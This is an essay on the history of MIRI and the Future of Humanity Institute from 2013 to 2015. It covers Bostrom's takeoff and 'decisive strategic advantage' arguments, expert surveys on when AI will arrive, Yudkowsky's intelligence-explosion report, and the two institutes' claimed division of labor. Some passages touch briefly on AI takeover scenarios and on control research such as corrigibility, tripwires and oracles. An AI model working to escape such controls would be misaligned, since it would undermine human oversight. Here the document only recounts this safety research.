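Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but once the AI does most of the work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If each improvement is then as hard as the last, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence, the two effects cancel and its intelligence grows linearly. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody knew how to measure.

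The speed of takeoff also affects who ends up in charge. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take over the world. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence months before the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is close behind for most of that time and can copy or steal the leader's ideas. Bostrom therefore thought one project would probably dominate after a fast takeoff, while several might share power after a slow one.

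He also considered the order in which technologies should arrive. His principle of "differential technological development" is that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Order can matter even if every technology eventually arrives. Suppose advanced nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 30% chance, but a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

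On these numbers, superintelligence should come first. But if it came later, people would have more time to make it safe, and if the extra years cut its risk from 30% to below about 22%, the reverse order would be better. The principle applies more clearly to research on controlling AI, which should come before the AI itself. This is a strategic argument for the kind of work MIRI had chosen, provided its mathematics helps with control.

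MIRI reported that its staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of the book in 2013. That is about two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person, which is generous help with someone else's book but a small fraction of the person-years spent writing it. MIRI listed these hours among its own unpublished strategic research for the year, so it counted some of its work on an Oxford book as its own output. According to Sandberg, a study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford discussed the work in progress, and papers on related topics came out of those discussions.

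The book gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) a much larger audience. FHI called the book the highlight of 2014 and counted more than 1,000 media pieces about the institute's research that year.

### Asking the experts for dates

For the book, Bostrom also wanted to know when experts expected advanced AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explained in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that most earlier polls had been small or had covered only one kind of expert. They sent a short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013.

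They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." They avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" in this central definition because they thought familiar terms would put some people off. Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, respondents had to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, or answer "never".

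| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI, Oxford 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
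| 100 of the most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The median year for a 10% chance of machines reaching the human level was 2022. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of that point, and 75% that they would do so within 30 years. The 30-year estimate was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited authors. Most respondents therefore did not expect the fast takeoff that worried Bostrom, although he could point out that a 10% chance was hardly negligible.

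The combined results depend heavily on who answered. AGI researchers supplied 42% of the responses, and the overall median of 2040 is the same as theirs. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The 31% chance of a bad outcome also comes mainly from the two conference groups. The figure was about one in five among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, which is still striking from people with little connection to Oxford. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences, so people who already knew them were the most likely to reply.

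Some people refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey because they thought the subject was silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not answered and pressed them by email. Only three replied, and they did not expect advanced AI to arrive especially late. Their answers are almost no evidence about the other 25, who may have shared Dreyfus's objection.

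The survey had smaller problems too. Anyone who belonged to two groups counted once in each, so fewer than 170 people may have answered. Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 "never" responses to the 90% question when they calculated the median. Treating "never" as later than any year would have kept the median at 2075 or moved it later. They also conceded that they should have explained what they meant by "most" professions.

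Müller and Bostrom's paper also includes an earlier poll, from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which shows how much results can depend on who is asked and how the question is put. About four in five of those who answered thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. The two polls do not contradict each other, because that is a harder standard than doing most jobs and the audiences were different. But neither gives a date that experts agree on. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to make well-founded predictions.

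### Later surveys

The copy of the paper that Müller and Bostrom (2025) posted online contains the survey answers from 2012 and 2013, not new ones. Other researchers have since run much larger surveys. Grace and several colleagues, some of them at FHI, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found, ran further surveys in 2022 and 2023.

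In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences gave a combined 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than the previous year's. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. Müller and Bostrom also asked about professions, so their 2040 date can't be compared directly with the 2047 date from a decade later.

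Larger samples reduce the bias from who chooses to reply, but people still become AI researchers partly because they are optimistic about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimated that this selection makes experts' predicted dates too early by an amount on the scale of decades, and by more for AGI researchers. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, the AGI group's median was only ten years earlier than the most-cited authors', but this comparison doesn't measure how much optimism affected both groups.

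### Yudkowsky on returns to intelligence

MIRI released Yudkowsky's 93-page report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on April 29, 2013, the same month it announced its shift to mathematics. The report asks what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. How far an intelligence explosion goes depends on whether each round of improvement is bigger or smaller than the one before.

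He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep the experiment safe because he understood the physics. Someone who had only watched the output while adding uranium could have been caught off guard by a dangerously fast rise.

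Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium. He used k as a label for three views about AI:

- **k below 1.** Each further gain in intelligence takes far more work than the last, so self-improvement soon fizzles out. Suppose an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gets back the logarithm of that number, which is 3. If it reinvests the 3 units, it gets the logarithm of 1,003, or about 3.001, so the second round adds almost nothing.
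- **k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up economic growth, but gradually. No single AI contributes much compared with a world economy of billions of people, just as no single person does today. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- **k far above 1.** An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, uses the gain to improve itself again, and soon leaves everyone behind.

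Yudkowsky held the last view. His main evidence was that evolution had not needed vastly more time for each new step toward human intelligence, which suggests that the steps were not getting much harder. He also argued that people had never been able to use science to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware and software. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would improve at the pace of human history. It is weaker evidence that one AI would outpace the rest of the world, because that also depends on how much of the useful research others are doing.

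Yudkowsky proposed making the argument more precise in three steps. Researchers would first express each person's view as a set of growth curves and state which curves they thought history had ruled out. They would then put the views into a common model, so that readers could see which assumptions led to which conclusions. The last and much more ambitious step was to assign probabilities to the possible curves and update them on the historical evidence. He expected even the finished model to answer only a few questions, mostly with a yes or no.

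He did not expect it to predict when AI would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated how powerful a computer would have to be to match the human brain. According to Yudkowsky, such computers existed by 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI had not arrived with them. Yudkowsky's median date for advanced AI was 45 years earlier than Shulman's, and the two were still trying to work out why. They had perhaps thought more about the subject than anyone else at MIRI, yet their estimates were much further apart than those of the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

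Yudkowsky wrote that a model confirming the intelligence explosion would be of little use to him, since he already believed in it and would not change his plans. It would still help persuade newcomers, and he thought a surprising result would be extremely valuable. But MIRI would fund the work only if it had a good chance of producing real answers, and he estimated that the full project would take at least as much work as a PhD thesis. His report was therefore mostly an invitation to do research that nobody had yet done.

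In a footnote, Yudkowsky also connected this work to MIRI's mathematics. A careful project might require its AI to prove that each change to its own code was safe, which would slow the project down compared with less careful competitors. So even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle might be of little use if takeoff was fast and a reckless project could finish first. MIRI needed to know the results of the strategy research even if others did it.

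### Grace's data on chess and other problems

MIRI published Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) partly to supply the historical evidence that Yudkowsky's proposal needed. Grace collected records of how fast programs had improved at tasks including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and simulating physical systems. She wanted to separate improvements in the programs from improvements in the computers running them. The distinction matters because an AI can rewrite its own software at once, but new chips may require a new factory.

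Grace's chess figures show how difficult this was. Elo ratings for chess players and programs predict results from the difference between two ratings. A player rated 50 points above an opponent should score about 57% of the available points. The best programs on a Swedish rating list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, and Grace then needed to know how much of that gain came from faster computers.

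One approach was to compare chess programs from different years on the same hardware. Komodo, the best program on another rating list in 2013, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, though nearly all of the progress since 2006 had come in a single jump. She gives the gap between Rybka 1.1 and a later version as 204 points, but the ratings she quotes, 2,892 and 3,102, differ by 210.

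The other approach was to look at a change of hardware. In 2008 the Swedish list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average, which Grace broke down as follows.

1. Other data suggested that doubling the number of processors was worth 30 to 60 points. Four times as many means two doublings, or 60 to 120 points.
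2. The new operating system was worth about 30 points.
3. This leaves between 0 and 30 of the 120 points for the doubling of processor speed.

Chess programmers on internet forums usually put a doubling of speed at 60 points, twice the top of this range, although Grace considered the numbers close. If processor speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained each year at 60 points per doubling, but only 15 at 30 points per doubling. Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress but warned that the estimates were very noisy. Half is a reasonable summary, but the data would also fit a third or two thirds.

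In the areas where Grace could compare them, better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as better hardware. That makes it more plausible that an AI could improve itself a good deal without new chips. But it doesn't give a value for Yudkowsky's k, which is a return on investment, because Grace could measure how much the programs improved but usually not how many people had worked on them or for how long. She also warned that people tend to keep records of problems on which progress is fast, so her averages were probably too high.

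Grace's evidence on machine learning has aged the worst. She found that improvements in accuracy were slowing in many areas, and she quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought systems for vision and language tended to get stuck well below human ability. But she also quoted a 2013 email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about a recent image-recognition contest, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had used a neural network to cut the error rate to 15% when everyone else was at 25%. AI Impacts later added a note to her results that machine learning seemed to have progressed much faster by 2017. Grace had recorded an early sign of that change, but nobody could have predicted its size from the averages in her report.

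### "When Will AI Be Created?"

Muehlhauser's blog post *When will AI be created?* (2013) reviewed the ways people had tried to predict advanced AI and found none of them reliable. Yudkowsky thought a model could not answer the question in the post's title. It was the most-read strategy piece MIRI published in 2013, with about 15,500 page views by the time of MIRI's annual review.

In the essay on MIRI's website, Muehlhauser argued that most expert surveys had badly biased samples. He also argued that experts generally predict well when they get regular feedback on their mistakes, and that nobody gets feedback on predictions about the first advanced AI. He relied partly on research by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala, who was by then at MIRI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, they had compared 95 predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another.

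Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. Someone who accepts this can't dismiss the problem as centuries away, but also shouldn't base all their plans on AI arriving in the next decade. Bostrom was similarly cautious in *Superintelligence*, where he reported the results of his own survey but thought that the respondents had put too little probability on late dates.

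### Did the two institutes do different kinds of work?

Bostrom wrote a finished book for a wide audience. Yudkowsky and Grace set out problems in working papers and asked others to continue the work. Müller and Bostrom collected opinions, while Grace collected measurements. But either institute could have done any of this, and FHI and the Singularity Institute had already worked together on a collection of AI predictions.

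Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked much the same questions. Low recalcitrance in Bostrom's terms is high returns on reinvested intelligence in Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also asked whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one AI or across the whole economy. The answer largely determines whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom commented on Yudkowsky's report, and Yudkowsky told his readers he was waiting for Bostrom's book. Shulman commented on drafts of Yudkowsky's report and the Oxford survey.

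The two institutes differed most clearly in how much they wanted to continue this work. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI should stop running large strategic research projects itself, because it had learned that good evidence about the long-term future took a great deal of work to produce. He thought it might take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to double the odds on an important question, which would move someone from 50% to about 67%. Interviews with experts took only a few hours of staff time each, while an in-depth analysis took between 10 and 60. Writing up the backlog of unexplained ideas that MIRI shared with FHI would also take less effort than coming up with new ones.

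For 2014 he planned at least four interviews a month, short descriptions of research projects for students, and help with promoting Bostrom's book. MIRI was not handing forecasting over to Oxford. He stopped the large projects because MIRI learned too little from them to justify the resources they took, and this would have been true even if FHI had not existed.

### Had forecasting moved to Oxford by 2014?

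Berkeley published at least as much forecasting as Oxford in 2013, if forecasting means predicting when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve. Besides the three works above, MIRI published a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen on predicting AGI with very little information, and Muehlhauser's first findings on how well people can plan decades ahead. Oxford had the survey, and Sandberg also describes a project on automation by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at an Oxford programme with close ties to FHI. Their widely quoted estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk was about existing occupations, not superintelligence.

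Even Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave only about four pages of its first chapter to expert opinion on AI timelines. An online group read the book in the autumn of 2014, and its guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* paired those pages with Muehlhauser's essay.

By the end of 2014, Oxford had produced the most influential work on strategy in the broader sense, and MIRI had decided to do less original strategy research. But the Oxford survey and most of the work on the book were finished before MIRI announced its plans for 2014, so they are not evidence that FHI took over work MIRI had given up. The people who did MIRI's forecasting also did not stop. Grace later ran much larger surveys than Müller and Bostrom's, and Muehlhauser returned to AI timelines in a study for Open Philanthropy, which he was still updating in 2016.

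## How explicit the division became in 2014

MIRI first wrote that it would leave most strategic research to FHI in June 2014, fourteen months after it announced its shift to mathematics. In February 2014 it had given a quite different reason for cutting back on strategy, and in March 2015 it described the arrangement as a "division of labor". Muehlhauser wrote all three documents, so they show how one person's explanation of the policy changed.

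### February 2014: what strategy research cost

In its review of 2013, MIRI judged its strategic and expository research by how much the work had achieved relative to the effort it took. Muehlhauser had wanted the research to test MIRI's assumptions, uncover facts that might change its plans, help other researchers get started, bring in useful contacts and explain MIRI's views.

Muehlhauser thought the interviews had won contacts, and readers often told him that a post had clarified something for them. The rest had gone slowly. Tests of MIRI's assumptions had produced weak confirmation at best. For example, the computer scientist Greg Morrisett agreed with a MIRI post arguing that mathematical proofs make software safer but don't guarantee safety. New facts had changed MIRI's views only slightly. Muehlhauser could not yet tell whether the work had helped other researchers. Yudkowsky's report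 on the intelligence explosion had led to Grace's study of algorithms, but only because MIRI commissioned it.

These results led him to stop running large strategy projects and instead write up what insiders already knew and describe open questions for others. He also wanted to question intelligent critics from the groups MIRI hoped to influence, such as AI researchers and very rich philanthropists. MIRI would answer their objections in writing, then go back to the critics to see whether they still held them.

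Muehlhauser thought graduate students might take up strategic questions if someone described suitable projects. Nick Beckstead had written his philosophy dissertation on shaping the far future partly because of conversations with people at FHI. Another student, João Lourenço, was writing his on moral enhancement after talking to people at MIRI and FHI.

This partly reversed MIRI's position of April 2013, when it valued new strategic research and doubted the value of more exposition. Muehlhauser now thought exposition was worth more per hour of work. The change was smaller than it looks, because he had already told Dai that he doubted only easy, introductory exposition.

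FHI came up in the review only as a collaborator. It shared MIRI's backlog of unexplained ideas, its researchers helped students find topics, and its director was about to publish a book that MIRI wanted to promote. Muehlhauser wrote that the field needed more researchers but did not suggest that FHI would take over the work MIRI stopped doing.

### June 2014: leaving the work to FHI

In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI listed three things that it would "continue to" do for the rest of the year:

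- decrease its public outreach and leave most of that work to others, including FHI, CSER, the AI researcher Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organization at MIT;
- finish a few strategic research projects and then do less of this too, "again leaving most of that work to FHI", plus CSER and FLI if they hired researchers;
- invest more in technical research.

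This was much plainer than anything in the April 2013 post or the February review. The condition about hiring also suggests that only FHI, of the three institutes, could do much strategic research at the time.

"Continue" was accurate for outreach, which MIRI had already cut in April 2013, partly because FHI and CSER were doing more of it. It was less accurate for strategy, because MIRI had not then given FHI's work as a reason for limiting its own. That July, Muehlhauser told donors in *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) that MIRI had moved "from movement-building to research". He cited six new strategic analyses alongside six major papers as evidence of progress, so strategy was then part of the research MIRI was moving toward.

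By October 2013 Muehlhauser was saying that FHI and other groups now did MIRI's earlier kinds of work, including strategy. The June 2014 plan continued that view. But read alone, the plan suggests that MIRI had been leaving strategy to Oxford since April 2013, and it gives no sign that in February 2014 MIRI had intended to publish interviews faster than in 2013.

Muehlhauser wrote that the reasons for MIRI's direction "remain largely the same" and that he was now more confident in it. MIRI had made technical progress on many fronts, and FHI, CSER and FLI had done well at outreach. That outreach, and Russell's conversations at conferences, had led AI researchers to begin asking what technical work they and their students could do.

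These are good reasons for MIRI to do more mathematics and less outreach, but they don't show whether Oxford would do enough strategic research, or do it well. Muehlhauser could have cited Bostrom's book, due out that summer, as evidence that it would, but he did not mention it in the plan. So MIRI gave no specific argument for leaving strategy to FHI, even in its clearest statement about doing so.

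MIRI also overstated how alone it was in doing technical work. It wrote that Friendly AI research is best done as a full-time career and that only MIRI offered such jobs. But according to Sandberg, FHI had already hired Armstrong and Dewey for technical AI safety research. Both statements can be true if "Friendly AI research" means work on MIRI's own agenda, but then it is to be expected that only MIRI was hiring for it.

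Money may have helped MIRI commit more firmly. A new donor, Jed McCaleb, gave about $525,000 in 2013, and Muehlhauser later wrote that this one donation let the research program move faster than he had planned. For 2014 MIRI set a "stretch" fundraising goal of $1.7 million to pay for more technical research. It raised about $1.24 million, after deciding to focus on recruiting instead.

### March 2015: "division of labor"

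In its review of 2014, MIRI said it had decided in 2013 to focus on its comparative advantage, defining open problems and making technical progress on them. It said it had been "fortunate to coordinate" with FHI, CSER, FLI and others, whose advantages were in public outreach, building coalitions, pitching the field to grant-makers, dealing with policymakers, "and more".

Muehlhauser left strategic research off this list. He may have meant "and more" to cover it, but everything he named was outreach or persuasion, much as in April 2013. In a note, he acknowledged forecasting and political challenges too, and wrote that MIRI had chosen to specialize in the technical ones. He did not say who would work on the others. The review gave the arrangement its clearest name but was vaguer about strategy than the June plan.

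The phrase "division of labor" comes from another note, in which Muehlhauser admitted that the reality was "more complex than I've described here." For example, he noted that FHI had made some technical progress in 2014 and that MIRI had done some public outreach.

The word "coordinate" comes closest to describing an agreement. Staff at the two institutes commented on each other's drafts and held workshops together, but Muehlhauser gave no example of a joint decision about who would do what. Organizations can also coordinate by watching what others are doing and choosing something else, which is roughly what he had described in 2013.

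The review made MIRI's aims look more consistent than they had been. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a new field of technical research. MIRI did not mention that goal in its April 2013 post. In June 2014 it discussed creating a field, but said it would put recruiting first wherever there was a steep tradeoff between the two.

### How much strategy work did MIRI drop?

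MIRI reported that it had reduced its strategic research in 2014 as planned. Its two annual reviews allow only a rough check of this, because the counts in both combine strategic and expository work.

| Type of output | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and book chapters | 12 | 5 |
| Analyses, mostly blog posts | 23 | 15 |
| Interviews with experts | 16 | 54 |

Without the interviews, the total fell from 35 in 2013 to 20 in 2014. The 2013 figure includes four chapters written in 2011 and 2012. The 2014 figure includes two papers that MIRI had already counted for 2013, one on selecting embryos for intelligence and one on why Friendly AI is needed. Excluding those chapters and repeated papers, the total still fell by about 40%, from 31 to 18.

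The number of interviews rose by even more than the other work fell, but interviews took much less time. If each took three hours, the 38 extra interviews took 114 hours, in which MIRI could have written between two and eleven in-depth analyses at 10 to 60 hours each. MIRI had also begun nearly all the interviews in 2013 or early 2014. In February Muehlhauser thought interviews were the most efficient way to achieve some of his goals, but midway through 2014 MIRI made them a lower priority because they seemed to be bringing diminishing returns. Again, the reason it gave had nothing to do with FHI.

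The analyses also changed in nature. Judging by their titles, about a third of the 15 in 2014 responded to what other people had written or said about AI, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle. This fits Muehlhauser's plan to answer critics. Such work is closer to explaining MIRI's position than to finding out anything new about the future.

But in March 2015 MIRI was still "putting the finishing touches" on two large pieces of strategy research from 2014. It had concluded in February that it shouldn't run projects of this kind, but these two may have been among those it had promised in June to finish.

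The papers are also hard to divide between the institutes. Three of the four papers that MIRI aimed at journals in 2013 had at least one co-author from FHI. Bostrom co-wrote at least three of the five papers and chapters on the 2014 list, including a chapter on the ethics of AI with Yudkowsky. Sandberg cites that chapter and the paper on embryo selection in his account of FHI's research. Each institute could count the same work as its own, so neither list shows exactly what one did without the other.

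### The reading group and AI Impacts

In February 2014 MIRI said it would publish a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to help more people finish the book and benefit from it. Muehlhauser (2014) then announced an online reading group for the book in *MIRI's September newsletter*. The group was still running in March 2015, and MIRI planned to turn its material into the guide once the group ended. MIRI also hosted Bostrom at UC Berkeley on his book tour.

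The reading group was partly publicity for an Oxford book, which MIRI now called "the best available summary of the problem MIRI exists to solve." But Muehlhauser had planned it as a way to get more researchers interested in strategy, the kind of work Oxford had done in the book. In June MIRI had said it would leave most outreach and most strategic research to others, and the reading group involved some of both.

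Grace's research project AI Impacts is a better test of how firmly MIRI had given up strategy. In March 2015 MIRI said it would contribute more articles to the project until the "earmarked funding" it had received for that purpose ran out. It did not name the donor or the amount. Muehlhauser explained that MIRI was happy to support such research if someone paid for it separately and it took little of the managers' time. Otherwise MIRI was concentrating on technical research.

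So MIRI was willing to do strategic research as long as it didn't take money or attention from the mathematics. If it had stopped because Oxford could do the job better, it would have made more sense to send the donor to Oxford. The arrangement also qualifies MIRI's 2013 argument that good strategic research is difficult to buy, since here a donor was buying some. But MIRI's condition about managers' time suggests that this worked only because it had someone who could do the research largely unsupervised, and the point of the 2013 argument had been that such people were scarce.

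### Technical research at Oxford

In July 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a workshop with MIRI, as part of the MIRIx program, "to develop the technical agenda for AI safety." The participants suggested new research ideas, commented on topics already on the agenda, and proposed strategic considerations for deciding what to include.

FHI named eight of the attendees. Three were its own researchers: Bostrom, Beckstead and the philosopher Toby Ord. Dewey came from a related Oxford program that Bostrom also directed, and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Christiano came from Berkeley, and Mark Gubrud from a committee concerned with robot weapons. Grace was the only person FHI listed under MIRI, and her published work there was on forecasting.

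Most of the Oxford participants were philosophers or strategists, and MIRI's three full-time technical researchers were not on the list. This would have been an odd group to discuss a technical agenda if the two institutes had strictly separated strategy from technical research. It makes more sense if choosing which technical problems to work on is itself a strategic question. For example, whether to study self-modification or ways of shutting an AI down depends partly on what kind of AI people are likely to build and how fast it will improve. MIRI could not choose its mathematics well if it left these questions entirely to Oxford.

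Oxford also contributed to the technical work, and MIRI to the strategic work. In a survey of research topics for people seeking grants, the Future of Life Institute thanked Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda. But it also thanked an Oxford MIRIx workshop, presumably this one, for analyzing and expanding that agenda, and Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, for a list of possible strategic research projects.

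Besides commenting on an agenda, Armstrong co-wrote a paper with MIRI's whole Friendly AI research team, Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. He was the only author from Oxford. MIRI announced the paper on October 18, 2014, describing its subject as a new problem area in Friendly AI research. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) examined how to build an AI that would let people correct it or shut it down.

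Armstrong was a natural choice because his 2010 report on making an AI indifferent to a particular event obviously applies to shutdown. An AI that doesn't care whether someone presses the off button has no reason to prevent it. FHI listed the paper on its own publications page, and MIRI counted it among its technical papers for the year. It is probably the best example of the "technical research progress" that Muehlhauser credited to FHI, although he didn't say which work he had in mind.

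FHI also had technical ideas that were not on MIRI's agenda. In *The Road Ahead*, an undated set of conference slides, Bostrom sorted several approaches to controlling advanced AI by who was pursuing them. He listed MIRI's research agenda, including the Löbian obstacle and corrigibility, under MIRI and eight other topics under FHI. Those eight included tripwires, oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) and "indirect normativity", which means having an AI work out what it should value instead of telling it directly.

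The lists differ partly in method. Many of MIRI's topics were about how an ideal agent should reason, while FHI's leaned more toward ways of limiting an AI or choosing its goals. But they overlap in places. For example, Bostrom listed utility indifference under MIRI, even though Armstrong, at Oxford, wrote the report on it.

Elsewhere in the slides, Bostrom drew an "AI track" that ran from philosophy, mathematics and theoretical computer science to building a system. Beside it he drew a "strategy track" that ran from the study of humanity's long-term prospects through policy to the management of a project. He did not match MIRI to one track and FHI to the other. He included both institutes in his list of research organizations the field would need over the next two years, but gave neither a special task, though he assigned "talent scouting" to CFAR.

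### Did FHI describe a division?

FHI wrote much less about the division of labor than MIRI did. In its short summary of 2014, FHI reported over 20 publications and policy reports but did not mention MIRI. The omission is weak evidence, because the summary is only a few sentences long and ends with an appeal for support. In its notice of the July workshop, FHI did acknowledge working with MIRI, but on the technical agenda, which was supposed to be MIRI's specialty.

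Sandberg's history is more informative because it is long and covers FHI's relations with other organizations. He calls CSER a "sibling institute" with the same core focus and its own path, and explains how an FHI administrator helped set it up. He writes nothing similar about MIRI in his chapters on FHI's history and AI research, though he cites joint FHI-MIRI papers. He presents corrigibility work as one of several approaches that FHI researchers explored.

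Sandberg names MIRI in the caption to a photograph from December 2012, in which people from the two institutes have breakfast after a conference and "think about future plans". The date may be significant, because MIRI began three months of strategic planning in January 2013. But Sandberg doesn't say whose plans they were thinking about or what they decided. He must have written the caption later, because MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute when the photograph was taken. The caption is evidence that the institutes discussed the future together, which we would expect anyway, but not that they agreed to divide the research.

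Sandberg also writes that FHI recognized that others might be better placed to handle many worthwhile subjects, and that it tried to work where its own "marginal benefit was greatest". This is close to MIRI's reasoning about comparative advantage, and an institute that followed it would pay attention to what MIRI was doing. However, Sandberg states it as a general principle and doesn't say that FHI applied it to MIRI or left the mathematics of AI to Berkeley. He also writes that FHI "formalized many discussions" from the early AI safety community, such as the argument that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. That sounds like what MIRI called expository research, but Sandberg doesn't say that FHI took this work over from anyone.

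None of these accounts from Oxford mentions an agreement or shows FHI accepting the role that MIRI described, so the division of labor is documented only from MIRI's side. MIRI could decide on its own to do less strategic research, but "leaving" the work to FHI also depended on FHI's choices, and there is no sign that FHI changed its plans in response.

A simpler explanation for FHI's work on strategy is its funding. According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School gave it £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study long-range technological change and its possible social effects. This was strategic research in a broad sense, and the program had begun in 2011, well before MIRI turned to mathematics. FHI also received £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 from Amlin, a reinsurance company, to study whether insurers were creating a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thought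 this project was useful but not a natural fit for the institute. FHI was therefore spending part of its time on insurance while MIRI was planning to leave it most of the strategic research on AI.

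## The people who changed roles

People mostly did not change roles along the lines of the division of labor, which would have sent strategists to FHI in Oxford and mathematicians to MIRI in Berkeley. MIRI hired technical researchers, but not from FHI. FHI had technical researchers of its own, including one from MIRI's circle, and strategists from both institutes went to work for a funder.

Job titles can make the ties between the institutes look closer than they were. A research fellow was an employee, while a research associate was usually an outside collaborator with another job. Robin Hanson, for example, was a professor as well as an FHI research associate. In late 2013 MIRI called Benja Fallenstein a research associate, several months before Fallenstein joined its staff.

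| Person | At MIRI | At FHI | Change of role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Research fellow; left by about the end of 2013 (exact date unconfirmed) | Research associate by 2021 (start unconfirmed) | Stayed in strategy |
| Daniel Dewey | Research associate by July 2012 | Employee from 2012 | Technical research, then grant-making by 2017 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Research associate (dates unconfirmed) | Employee from 2011 | Mixed technical, strategic and popular work |
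| Nick Beckstead | No known post | June 2013 to November 2014 (one secondary source) | Research, then grant-making |
| Katja Grace | Visiting researcher in 2013 | Affiliated by 2017 (terms unconfirmed) | Stayed in forecasting |
| Paul Christiano | Workshop participant from 2012 | Workshop participant in 2014 | Technical puzzle, then strategy, then technical research |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Employee throughout | No known post | Strategy to mathematics in spring 2013 |
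| Luke Muehlhauser | Director until June 1, 2015 | No known post | Management to research at GiveWell |
| Nate Soares | Research fellow from April 2014, director from June 1, 2015 | No known post | Mathematics to management |

### Shulman's departure

If MIRI had wanted to transfer its strategy work to Oxford, Shulman would have been the obvious person to send. According to an undated biography on the website The World Transformed, at the Singularity Institute he studied the possible consequences of different routes to machine intelligence and used existing evidence, such as evolutionary history, to estimate how feasible those routes were. He had a philosophy degree and had worked at a hedge fund and a law firm, so MIRI could not easily have reassigned him to mathematical logic.

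In April 2013 MIRI expected him to spend nearly the whole year on strategy, but around the end of that year it was already referring on its blog to "his time as a MIRI research fellow" in the past tense.

In February 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI should stop running large strategy projects because they cost too much for what they achieved. By then MIRI had also lost Shulman, its main strategist, and would probably have produced less strategic research whatever its policy was. Some of the fall in its output in 2014 may be due to his departure. It is also possible that Shulman left because MIRI was turning to mathematics. It is hard to tell without knowing exactly when he left or why.

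It is also unclear whether Shulman moved from MIRI to Oxford. The EA Forum wiki entry *Carl Shulman*, last edited in February 2021, lists him as a research associate at FHI, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and a former director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The entry gives no dates for these roles, and a research associateship was not normally a job.

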